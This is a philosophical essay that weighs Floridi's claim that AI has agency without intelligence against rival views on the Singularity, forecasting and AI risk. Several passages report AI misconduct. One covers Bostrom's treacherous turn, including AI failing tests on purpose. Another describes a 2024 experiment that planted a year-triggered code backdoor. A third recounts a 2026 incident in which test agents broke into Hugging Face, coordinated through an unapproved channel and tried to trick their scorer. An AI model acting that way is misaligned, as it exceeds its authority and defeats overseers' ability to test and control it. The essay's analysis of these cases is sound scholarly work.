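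Much of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models with the right extensions might already count as "autonomous agents", if the term means only automatic systems that perform a series of tasks efficiently. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, observes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, and that this use is in tension with the word's philosophical meanings.

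But Barandiaran and Almendros also object to more than the word. Minds evolved from agency, not from playing chess, so they think that granting that language models are agents puts them on a path towards having minds. Floridi says that these models are not a step towards the AI of science fiction, so he needs to explain why agency led to intelligence in animals but won't in machines. The obvious explanation is that animals have bodies and needs of their own, but his critics use that same difference to deny that machines are agents.

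Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, complains that Floridi and others assume that artificial systems can act. This is a fair criticism of the 2023 article, but the 2004 criteria are an attempt to say what acting requires. Wong proposes that researchers examine both a system's behaviour and its internal structure. Behaviour alone is a poor guide because people attribute agency even to animated triangles. But a list of required parts based on studies of humans and animals could exclude agents that work differently.

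Calling AI an agent may also affect who gets blamed when something goes wrong. Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency emerges from social interactions and isn't a property of a system. They warn that convincing the public that models are agents can deflect blame from the companies that make them. Floridi and Sanders guard against this by separating an agent's morality from its responsibility, so a program could act badly while its makers remained responsible. People outside philosophy could easily lose that distinction, because they usually hold agents responsible for what they do.

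### Is success at new tasks enough?

Others object that Floridi concedes too little. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a former research director there, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the leading models of the time already had general intelligence, despite many flaws. The models covered a wide range of subjects, tasks and languages, and given instructions or a few examples, they could do things that nobody had specifically trained them for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was extremely slow by modern standards but already general-purpose. Norvig does not object to the word "agent". Wong points out that the standard AI textbook, which Norvig co-wrote, defines the field as the study of agents.

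Their argument exposes a weakness in the dishwasher comparison. A dishwasher does one job in one box, so nobody calls it intelligent. The ability to do many unfamiliar jobs is much closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, and it is what Legg and Hutter's definition measures. Striano says in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems amounts to intelligence probably depends on how we define intelligence. If so, Floridi and Norvig could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

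The two explanations still lead to different expectations of future models. If success depends on enveloping, models should succeed only in environments adapted to them, whereas if they have a general ability, they should also succeed in environments nobody has prepared.

*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* challenges both parts of Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence". It argues that language models have some intelligence, and it questions whether they are agents, on the grounds that an agent is something that things can be "up to".

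Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions instead of giving a simple yes or no: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A thermostat directly changes a room's temperature but does not plan, while a chess program looks many moves ahead but affects only the game. A software agent that spends a day repairing a program plans more and has more direct impact than a chatbot that answers one question.

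Dung's dimensions are more informative than the 2004 criteria, and they make Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence harder to maintain. Planning and acting for reasons are a large part of what people mean by intelligence, so a machine that ranks much higher on these dimensions will also seem more intelligent. We can naturally say that a dishwasher has agency without intelligence. But to say the same of a machine that plans for weeks and revises its plans for good reasons, Floridi would have to hold that understanding is something beyond these abilities.

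He could still deny that any machine truly acts for reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. It considers the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that a model's words can refer to things in the world because its internal states correspond to those things. Even if that is right, the words could refer to something without the model meaning anything by them.

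### Places that nobody adapted

Floridi can argue that decades of digitisation had already turned much of life into text and data that computers can process, even though people wrote most of the web for each other and not for language models. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly compare the internet to an assembly line, which makes automation possible by constraining what happens around the machine. A software agent can book a hotel room, for example, partly because hotels already take bookings through online forms. Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI progress is more likely to speed up in coding and mathematics, where exact rules make results easy to check, which also fits Floridi's comparison with chess.

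Conversation fits this account much less well. The rules of a language, like those of football, restrict what people do without listing the possible moves, and storing text on a computer doesn't turn it into a game like chess. Yet language models have passed for human in conversations of up to 15 minutes.

Computer security raises a different problem. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. Besides flaws the organisers had planted, the systems found 18 real ones. Program code has exact rules, so Floridi could still count it as a suitable environment. But nobody had adapted this code to help AI find its flaws. If "enveloping" covers every environment with exact rules, or every environment where a machine happens to succeed, it no longer explains why machines succeed.

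A better test is how much work people did beforehand to suit the machine. Dishwashers need a purpose-built box and careful loading. Driverless taxis need much less because they use ordinary streets, although companies often map those streets in detail first. A language model may need no preparation of its surroundings to answer an unusual question. Its training has adapted it to a world that people made for themselves, which is the reverse of enveloping. So enveloping explains dishwashers and warehouse robots well but only part of what language models do. Robots that could work in kitchens nobody had rearranged for them would weaken the explanation further.

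Businesses still have good reason to practise enveloping, because a machine that needs less skill is usually cheaper. Alessandro Blasimme, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, asks how far rearranging the world to suit AI turns people into means rather than ends.

### Normal technology and cultural technology

Two other accounts published in 2025 also reject both camps. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, in the journal Science, is by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Each account leads us to expect something that the others don't:

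| Account | What AI resembles | What we should expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi | A new kind of agent | Machines do well where people have adapted the environment and badly elsewhere |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Electricity or the internet | Large economic effects take decades, even if the models improve quickly |
| Farrell and colleagues | Print, libraries and markets | Models are better at passing on and recombining what people know than at discovering things |

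Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing products and adopting them. When electric motors first replaced steam engines in factories, productivity hardly rose. The main benefits took about forty years to appear because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. This is Floridi's enveloping on the scale of an industry, with a timescale that he does not give. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

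Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, which expects superhuman AI much sooner than they do. He pointed out that many doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor had already replied to a version of this objection, noting that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

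Slow adoption outside AI companies is a weak objection to an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside one. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding to Claude without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Slow adoption would matter mainly because it would reduce the revenue that pays for chips. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of their opponents. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore can't rule out a Singularity without a separate argument that strong AGI is far off.

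Farrell and colleagues hold that large models give people access to information that others have accumulated, as writing and print do. They also compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense complicated information into simpler forms. A price, for example, sums up much of what buyers and sellers know. On this view, asking whether a model is intelligent is rather like asking whether a library is. It is more useful to ask who will get paid for producing information and whether culture will become more uniform. Neither Floridi's criteria nor a comparison with electricity would prompt these questions.

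Gopnik's experiments support the expectation about discovery. In a 2023 study, she and two colleagues asked children and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, offering a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The children usually chose the teapot, because they could trace around its base. The models chose it less often and were more likely to choose the ruler, which people associate with compasses.

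Critics can answer that this describes models trained only to predict text. AlphaZero learnt chess without any human games, and developers now also train language models by rewarding correct solutions, including ones that nobody has written down. GPT-6 Astra's score on Chollet's puzzles suggests that models have much less difficulty with new problems than they did in 2023. The comparison with a library also leaves out that these systems carry out tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a very similar "talking library", but they stress that people can give it commands and that it can command other systems. The predictions about culture and payment could come true even if the models can discover things, since they depend on how many people get their information through the models.

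## Are the two positions held on faith or from interest?

Floridi also tries to explain why people believe the Singularitarians' three dogmas. He suggests that believers predict the Singularity for dates nobody will be able to check, that they believe on faith, and that some have money at stake. We can compare each suggestion with what believers have said and done. AItheists deserve the same scrutiny, since Floridi calls them a Church too.

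### Conveniently distant dates

Floridi writes that Singularitarians like the Singularity to be close enough to worry about, but far enough away that they won't be around to be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, had already tested two ideas of this kind. They used 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. For 95 of these, Armstrong could work out a single date by which the predictor expected human-level AI.

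Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a very similar pattern. Many people had therefore been saying for decades that AI was about twenty years away, which supports Floridi's suspicion. But nearly two-thirds of the predictors chose some other distance. And although a date twenty years away may spare a forecaster embarrassment for much of a career, most people who choose one expect to live to see it.

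The other idea was the Maes-Garreau law, Kevin Kelly's 2007 proposal that people expect a marvellous technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. Floridi's joke is almost the reverse, since the date falls just after the believer has died. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of it in either direction, so neither idea fits most of the predictors.

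AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test, on a later version of the same data. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, older people would expect it much sooner than younger people. The correlation between age and expected waiting time was practically zero (−0.017). AI Impacts adds that the law may still hold for predictions about copying human minds into computers, since that might save the predictor's life more directly.

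Recent forecasters say more precisely what they are predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050.

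Multiplying the two kinds of answer gives a rough overall chance for each date:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The institute also asked superforecasters, who, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), mostly earned that title by accurately forecasting world events. They too gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047. Both medians are 21 to 24 years ahead, in the same range as many of the failed predictions, which is a reason to treat them cautiously. But the experts also put about a fifth of their probability within 13 years, so part of their forecast can be tested fairly soon.

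Even then, the panel will decide whether AGI exists by vote, not by measurement. This kind of question is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error in how it had presented one, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's date for the Singularity is not 2050 either. A machine could transform AI research without surpassing the best accountants, and surpassing them all might not be enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

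### Heaven, hell and the Singularity

Many writers besides Floridi have compared belief in the Singularity with religion. The most detailed comparison is in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. He identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds the same elements in popular books about robotics and AI.

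His main examples are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci and Robinson (2019) explain in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that both men complain about slow and mortal biological minds and expect people to escape by transferring themselves into machines. Even the order of events is similar. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces it with a new world. In the technological version, machines first make Earth a paradise, and then machine life replaces biological life.

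In a related argument, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot suggests that fear of death helps to explain the appeal of the promise of immortality as software, as it may help to explain the appeal of an afterlife. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence compared the Singularity to religion before he found Floridi's article. *Future of AI 5* describes the Singularity as a day of judgement that leads either to heaven, as uploaded minds, or to hell, with killer robots. Lawrence worried that it was distracting people from present problems such as the use of medical records without patients' consent.

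The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil and Moravec well, but it fits Good and Chalmers much less, because their arguments for an intelligence explosion include no promise of eternal life. A likeness to religion is also poor evidence that a theory is false. When Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a tiny beginning, some physicists distrusted the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. The astronomical evidence was a better basis for judging the theory, and it eventually supported him.

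*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that people who believe in the Singularity are fideists, meaning that they hold the belief on faith, without proof or evidence. The Bringsjords consider beliefs about things "at once weighty and unseen", such as miracles, and conclude that belief in the Singularity has neither rationalist nor empiricist support. In a later version, written with Paul Bello, they allow that the Singularity may still happen.

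The Bringsjords set a very high standard for a belief not to count as faith. They point out that Chalmers's first premise is not certain, because human minds might be able to compute things that no Turing machine can. That is logically possible, but Chalmers never claimed to be certain. By their standard, a government that builds a sea wall for the storms of 2060 is also acting on faith. Vinge replied that people planning for future technology can rarely have proofs or decisive experiments, so they have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

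### Forecasts that could fail

Floridi adds that Singularitarianism, like all views based on faith, is irrefutable. This is true if believers say only that superintelligence will arrive one day, but several of the best-known have given dates. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, which calls the Singularity a "faith-based initiative", quotes Vinge's claim in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". He knew that enthusiasts always seemed to be thirty years from success, so he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, and anyone can check his second prediction after 2030.

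Floridi also wishes that Singularitarians were as bold as Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, who promised to eat his words if the internet did not collapse in 1996. In 1997 Metcalfe put his article in a food processor and drank it. But Kurzweil had made a public bet in 2002, thirteen years before Floridi's complaint. He and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a Turing test with two-hour interviews by 2029. The programs that passed Turing tests in 2025 and 2026 did so in conversations of at most 15 minutes, so they did not settle the bet.

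Kurzweil has also made many smaller predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes those in his 1999 book among five famous cases, alongside Dreyfus's criticism of AI and Searle's Chinese room. Kurzweil judged 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 to be correct, but volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated fewer than half of them true. Kurzweil is often wrong and grades himself generously, but his forecasts can be refuted.

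Believers have sometimes revised their forecasts too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Religious groups also revise their dates. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ's return by March 1844, and they changed the date to October only because the first had passed. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures model originally used METR's measurements of the coding tasks AI can complete, so new measurements could move the forecast in either direction long before the predicted date. The model may still be wrong about how those measurements relate to AGI.

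METR's measurements also provide an early check on forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The institute asked the panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts may have expected too little progress in this area, which is not the mistake Floridi attributes to believers.

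The AItheists' central claim, that machines understand nothing, is harder to refute than any of these forecasts, because nothing a machine achieved would count against it. Searle gave an argument for the claim, so its irrefutability doesn't show that he held it on faith. Irrefutability therefore doesn't show that Singularitarians rely on faith either.

### If the machine behaves well

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, makes a narrower comparison with religion, and says he makes it out of sympathy. The paper begins with the problem of evil. In its example, a deer burns to death in a forest fire that nobody sees. The argument is that the deer's suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably" because, they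 say, humans know too little to judge what reasons God might have.

Danaher finds the same reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics had suggested keeping a new AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many tests. Bostrom answered that a clever AI with harmful goals would behave well only until people could no longer stop it, a change he called the "treacherous turn". It might also fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it was. So people can't infer from a machine's good behavior that it is safe.

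Someone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding ought to help, but a sceptical theist seems unable to rule out that the suffering serves some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has a similarly awkward consequence. If a machine can hide its intelligence, a dangerous one may already exist, perhaps in a self-driving car, and be waiting for its chance. One could conclude that Bostrom's idea is absurd and that people should keep trusting careful tests, or accept the idea and conclude that AI research should stop at once. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, but he wants people to agree on how likely a scenario must be before it is taken seriously.

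Suppose a new machine is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, safe machines pass every test, and each test has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a deceptive one. Passing one test raises the chance that the machine is safe from 50 to 53 per cent. Passing twenty raises it to 89 per cent if the tests are independent. If a deceptive machine can recognise every test, the chance stays at 50 per cent however many tests the machine passes.

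Researchers can investigate how often tests catch deceptive machines, whereas nobody can run trials on God. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, and code with deliberate security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The researchers planted it themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that machines develop such plans on their own. But it does show that good behaviour in tests can be misleading, so that claim doesn't have to rest on faith.

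### Who gains?

Floridi's remaining explanation is financial interest. Schmidt made his five-year forecast about the Turing test when Google was buying AI companies, and Floridi replied that the last people one should ask whether something is possible are those with "abundant financial reasons" to say that it is. Schmidt's forecast of five years turned out to be too short. Floridi has since pointed to Elon Musk, who signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development and launched his own AI company a few months later.

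Warnings can serve the same purpose as promises, because a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful. Religion News Service quotes the science writer Adam Becker, who says that people who predict destruction by superintelligence, even sincerely, "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem.

But many believers have no financial stake. Good published his argument in 1965, when there was almost no AI industry, and Chalmers is a professor of philosophy. The superforecasters qualified by predicting world events accurately, and their median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'. If the belief came mainly from money, we would expect the superforecasters to be more doubtful than the experts, some of whom work in the industry.

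Some people in the industry also seem to be arguing against their own interests. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", although a slower pace would presumably cost many of them money. They could still be acting from self-interest, since limits on AI development may protect the leading companies from newcomers. But if promises, warnings and calls for restraint all count as salesmanship, nothing a company's employees say could count against the theory that they speak from interest, and the theory would be as irrefutable as Floridi says Singularitarianism is.

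Sceptics have motives too. Turing discussed people who believe that machines can't think because the consequences would be "too dreadful". He expected this attitude mostly among intellectuals, since they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He also considered the religious objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines. He replied that this would limit God's power, since an almighty God could presumably give a soul to a machine.

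Sceptics can have financial interests as well. Landgrebe runs an AI company, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to describe its products as ordinary tools. Floridi disclosed in 2015 that he sat on a Google advisory council, which dealt with the right to be forgotten, not AI. The reputations of many academic critics also depend on their having been right about the limits of machines.

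None of these motives makes a claim false. A company that sells insulin profits when people believe that insulin works, and insulin does work. If someone would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, their saying it is no evidence either way, and we should look for evidence elsewhere. Motives matter most when we have to take somebody's word for something. We should be cautious about Anthropic's estimates of how much Claude speeds up the company's research, because outsiders have seen only a redacted version of METR's report. Chalmers's premises and Searle's Chinese room don't require this caution, because readers can examine each step themselves.

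## Does the case against both positions hold up?

Readers can examine Floridi's own position just as closely. Floridi wrote in 2022 that good philosophy is "almost always in the boring middle", and he presents his view as the sensible alternative to two extremes. But the camps he describes disagree about two different things, and he isn't in the middle on either:

| | Can computers think? | Does AI cause serious problems? |
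|---|---|---|
| Singularitarians, as Floridi describes them | They will | Yes, machines may come to dominate people |
| AItheists, as Floridi describes them | No | No |
| Floridi | No | Yes, people may misuse machines |

Floridi has openly agreed with Searle about computers. In an interview published in 2024, he said a recorded discussion he had with Searle about the Chinese room wasn't very interesting because they had nothing to debate.

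This view is consistent, since machines that don't think can still cause trouble, and it could be right without being in the middle. But it is further from the middle than being undecided about whether a computer could ever understand anything.

### Floridi's own "cannot" claims

Floridi criticises AItheists for saying what computers cannot do, but he makes similar claims himself. Floridi (2023) wrote that language models do not reason or understand and have nothing to do with the mental processes of animals. In the interview published in 2024, he described a chess program that beats everybody but keeps playing through a fire alarm until it burns with the building.

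That is true of chess programs, and it repeats Dreyfus's point that rule-following programs can't tell what matters, but it isn't true of AI in general. If a language model is playing chess and reads that the fire alarm has gone off, it will normally tell its opponent to leave the building.

The chess example is also hard to reconcile with Floridi's favourite comparison. He told Public Seminar that guests who see clean dishes can't tell whether he or the dishwasher washed them, so we can't infer from a result what produced it. If so, a program's failure to notice a fire can't show that it lacks understanding. Floridi could answer that failures count as evidence although successes don't, as in his comparison of the Turing test to a driving test. That rule is reasonable, but under it he loses evidence each time a machine stops making a mistake he has cited.

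Floridi has also been inconsistent about whether true AI is possible. In 2022 he said that it involves no contradiction, unlike a happily married bachelor. In the later interview he called "artificial intelligence" a contradiction in terms, because nothing artificial is intelligent, and compared it to a happily married bachelor. He was complaining about a name and may have spoken loosely, but the two statements need very different support. Intelligent machines could be ruled out without evidence if they were a contradiction, but if they are merely implausible, new evidence could make them less so, and Floridi would have to keep checking for it.

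Floridi could reconcile the statements by saying, as Searle does, that no computer can be intelligent, though some other artefact might be. He would then be relying on Searle's argument for computers and on a forecast about engineering for other artefacts.

### Does anyone belong to the two camps?

Hardly anyone in this debate holds the whole AItheist position. Searle allowed that some kinds of machine could think, and Bishop fears autonomous machines although he accepts the Chinese room argument. Floridi includes Dreyfus's books among the AItheists' works, but Dreyfus did not call AI harmless. He warned in *What Computers Can't Do* that people might come to think of themselves as machines, which worried him more than superintelligent computers did. Floridi's warning about "real, human stupidity, not imaginary artificial intelligence" is very similar, and he credits Dreyfus with the remark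 about climbing a tree to reach the moon.

A more recent example is Thinking in Public's *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026), a blog post compiled from answers to journalists. It says that there is no evidence of consciousness, will or intentions in AI, and that current designs provide no mechanism for them. It still discusses nuclear weapons, faulty welfare systems and unaccountable companies, whereas an AItheist would conclude that there is nothing to discuss.

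Floridi's objection to the AItheists' last step is correct and easy to make. But the writers he cites as AItheists mostly agree with him, so his real dispute is with the Singularitarians.

The Singularitarian label fits better. In the remarks Floridi quotes, Bill Gates expected machine intelligence to be strong enough to cause concern a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs. Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could" end the human race. Elon Musk said that "if I were to guess", AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence, and he called for some regulation. These claims resemble Floridi's three dogmas in content, but the speakers offer them as a forecast, a possibility and a guess, and hold them much less firmly than dogmas.

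The same is true of the philosophers. Chalmers's conclusion holds only if nothing prevents people and machines from using their abilities. In *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, a close reading of Bostrom and Floridi, Simeone (2022) notes that Bostrom says general AI "may" arrive this century and allows that superintelligence need not end in catastrophe. Bostrom also complained that "inane Terminator pictures" were hindering serious discussion. Floridi answers the Singularitarians largely with films, including *The Terminator*, so much of his criticism doesn't apply to Bostrom.

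Turing is hard to place too, although Floridi cites him against both camps. He rejected most claims about what machines can never do, but he also gave a conditional warning in 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. If a machine can think, Turing said, it might think more intelligently than people do, and people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they controlled it by switching off the power at the right moments. He called this a new danger which "can give us anxiety".

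### From "we don't know how" to "it won't happen"

Floridi says "never" mainly because nobody has any idea how to begin building true AI. People were once in this position with nuclear power. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction about a day later, and the first reactor was running by the end of 1942.

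One example shows only that ignorance can end quickly. The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016), an angry reply to one of Floridi's newspaper columns, argued that something may still happen even though it hasn't happened yet. That is true, but it is also true of cold fusion, which people have been trying to achieve since 1989. Without some idea of what is missing, we can't tell from the history of technology which of these cases AI resembles.

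In the interview published in 2024, Floridi answered people who say that we must be able to build a brain because nature has done it. Nature also made the solar system, he said, and people may come to understand the solar system completely without ever being able to build one. This is a good reply to the claim that nature's success guarantees ours. But we can't build a solar system because we would have to gather and move enormous quantities of matter, whereas a brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and consists of common elements. We mainly lack the knowledge to build a brain, and nobody can say how long it will take to acquire.

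Floridi also calls the human mind largely a mystery and compares brain scientists to explorers who have only just landed on the beach of a continent. If we know so little about what intelligence requires, we can't be confident that machines will never have it, any more than we can be confident that they soon will.

Floridi partly admits that "never" is a forecast that could be wrong. His full statement in 2022 was that the answer is "'not now, not never', to the best of our knowledge". Because of that final qualification, we have to ask how likely the forecast is to be wrong and what would follow if it were.

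### Small chances of very large losses

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone this century, the same figure that Chalmers used for the chance of a singularity. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 80 million deaths. If a hundred researchers could reduce the danger by a thousandth, from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent, they would save 80,000 lives on average, or 800 each, which few careers achieve. So someone who thinks superintelligence will probably never exist can still want people to prepare for it.

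The argument depends on how likely extinction is. If the chance is one in a trillion, the average loss is less than a hundredth of one death, and the researchers should do something else. Some people avoid this result by counting future generations. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. If all of them are counted, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an average loss of 10,000 lives.

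If a small chance of disaster is enough to justify action, anyone can demand almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. However little the man believes the promise, the mugger can always offer more. Floridi makes the same objection when he jokes about carrying a wooden stake in case of vampires. The argument from small chances is therefore sound when the chance is something like 1 per cent, but it requires evidence that the chance is that high.

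Simeone says Bostrom thinks the mere logical possibility of superintelligence is enough to justify planning for it. But the words she quotes from him are about whether to estimate its probability. He wrote that "refusing to offer probabilistic predictions would not make the epistemic problem go away" but would only hide it. He wants people to say how likely they think superintelligence is, so that others can challenge their estimates.

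Thinking in Public replies that nobody can give a probability for extinction by AI. A proper estimate needs a model of the process, similar cases and data to check it against, and we have none of these. That is why some people say 10 per cent and others 99. The post calls these numbers opinions, and is right that newspapers shouldn't report them as measurements.

Yet the post's title says that AI will *not* kill us all, which is also a confident prediction. Evidence too poor to support "10 per cent" is also too poor to support "practically zero". A government that ignores a risk because nobody can measure it acts as though the risk were negligible. That may be the right choice, but the government needs a better reason for it than the lack of data.

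Wilks, an AI researcher who worked on language, doubted that people are any good at judging or dealing with enormous but very unlikely events. He pointed out that they have dealt badly even with global warming, which is far more likely. This is a reason to distrust both precise figures for AI and the feeling that a danger is too strange to take seriously.

### Present harms

Floridi's best reply is that attention is scarce. In 2022 he called the fear of superintelligence "a rich-world preoccupation" and "irresponsibly distracting". He pointed to a problem that already exists, citing a 2019 report that 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water and 3 billion had no basic handwashing facilities.

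Simeone connects this with what the literary scholar Rob Nixon calls "slow violence", harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, mostly to poor people. Stories about machines suddenly destroying humanity attract more attention than this kind of harm. Thinking in Public adds cases in which software caused it. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an automated risk system, and the scandal brought down the government. An Australian scheme sent hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices, and the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters on the evidence of faulty accounting software.

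These examples show, as Floridi holds, that harmful software need not be intelligent, but they don't show that concern about superintelligence made any of the harm worse. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such concern distracts people from present harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't measure what newspapers print or parliaments debate, so there could still be some distraction there. But Floridi and Thinking in Public assert that there is a distraction without offering evidence.

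The United Nations has considered both kinds of danger. According to elDiarioAR's *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA*, a UN panel of 40 experts published a preliminary report in July 2026 that recognised the danger of losing control of AI, along with secrecy in its development and its potential to increase inequality. One panel member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, considers apocalyptic talk itself a problem, possibly a bigger one than the technical limits of today's software.

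Some precautions also serve both purposes. Independent testing and clear limits on what a program may do would have helped the Dutch families, and would also help control a much more capable machine.

Floridi's appeal to the need for clean water would count equally against his own work on how software nudges people's choices, since that work doesn't supply water either. He would no doubt reply that nudging is real and superintelligence isn't. But his argument would then depend on how likely superintelligence is, and the urgency of other problems is not evidence about that.

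### Do machines need minds to be dangerous?

In 2022, Floridi also concludes from his comparison of AlphaGo with a dishwasher that any apocalyptic vision of AI "can be disregarded". He says the serious risk is that people may misuse the technology.

Floridi reasons that AI will cause no catastrophe of its own because computers don't think. This is close to the AItheists' last step, which he rejects. His conclusion follows only if a catastrophe can be caused only by something that thinks. He is in a poor position to assume that, because he also holds that machines can act successfully without understanding anything.

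An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. The Decoder reports that AI agents OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said the agents had done this on their own. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with METR, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents coordinated through an unapproved channel and tried to trick the program that scored them.

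These agents need not have been conscious or have understood what they were doing. They pursued a goal, worked together and adapted, so they are a better example of agency without intelligence than a dishwasher is. But their behavior is hard to reconcile with the claim that misuse is the only serious risk. A criminal who orders a program to break into a company misuses it, whereas OpenAI wanted to measure its agents' skills and did not want them to attack another company.

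Thinking in Public replies that "agents do not escape", because people give them their computing power, energy, money and access. An agent that receives a goal without limits will pursue it blindly, just as the magic turned King Midas's food and children to gold because he forgot to exclude them from his wish. The post blames companies that give agents broad permissions without supervision, and adds that researchers have spent thirty years studying how to restrain such software.

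The reply is right that people rather than the software are responsible for the incident. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and failed to contain them. METR wants investigators to find out what "motives" drove such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them, and that inquiry also leads back to decisions people made.

But who is responsible for a danger is a separate question from what the danger is. If a dog bites a child, the owner is responsible whether he set the dog on the child or left the gate open. Courts still treat the two cases differently, and the remedy for the second is a better gate. People also did not grant the agents all of their access, since nobody at Hugging Face let them in. Thinking in Public itself calls a legitimate task that runs out of control "the realistic" trigger for disaster, and mentions the 2010 stock-market crash caused by automated trading.

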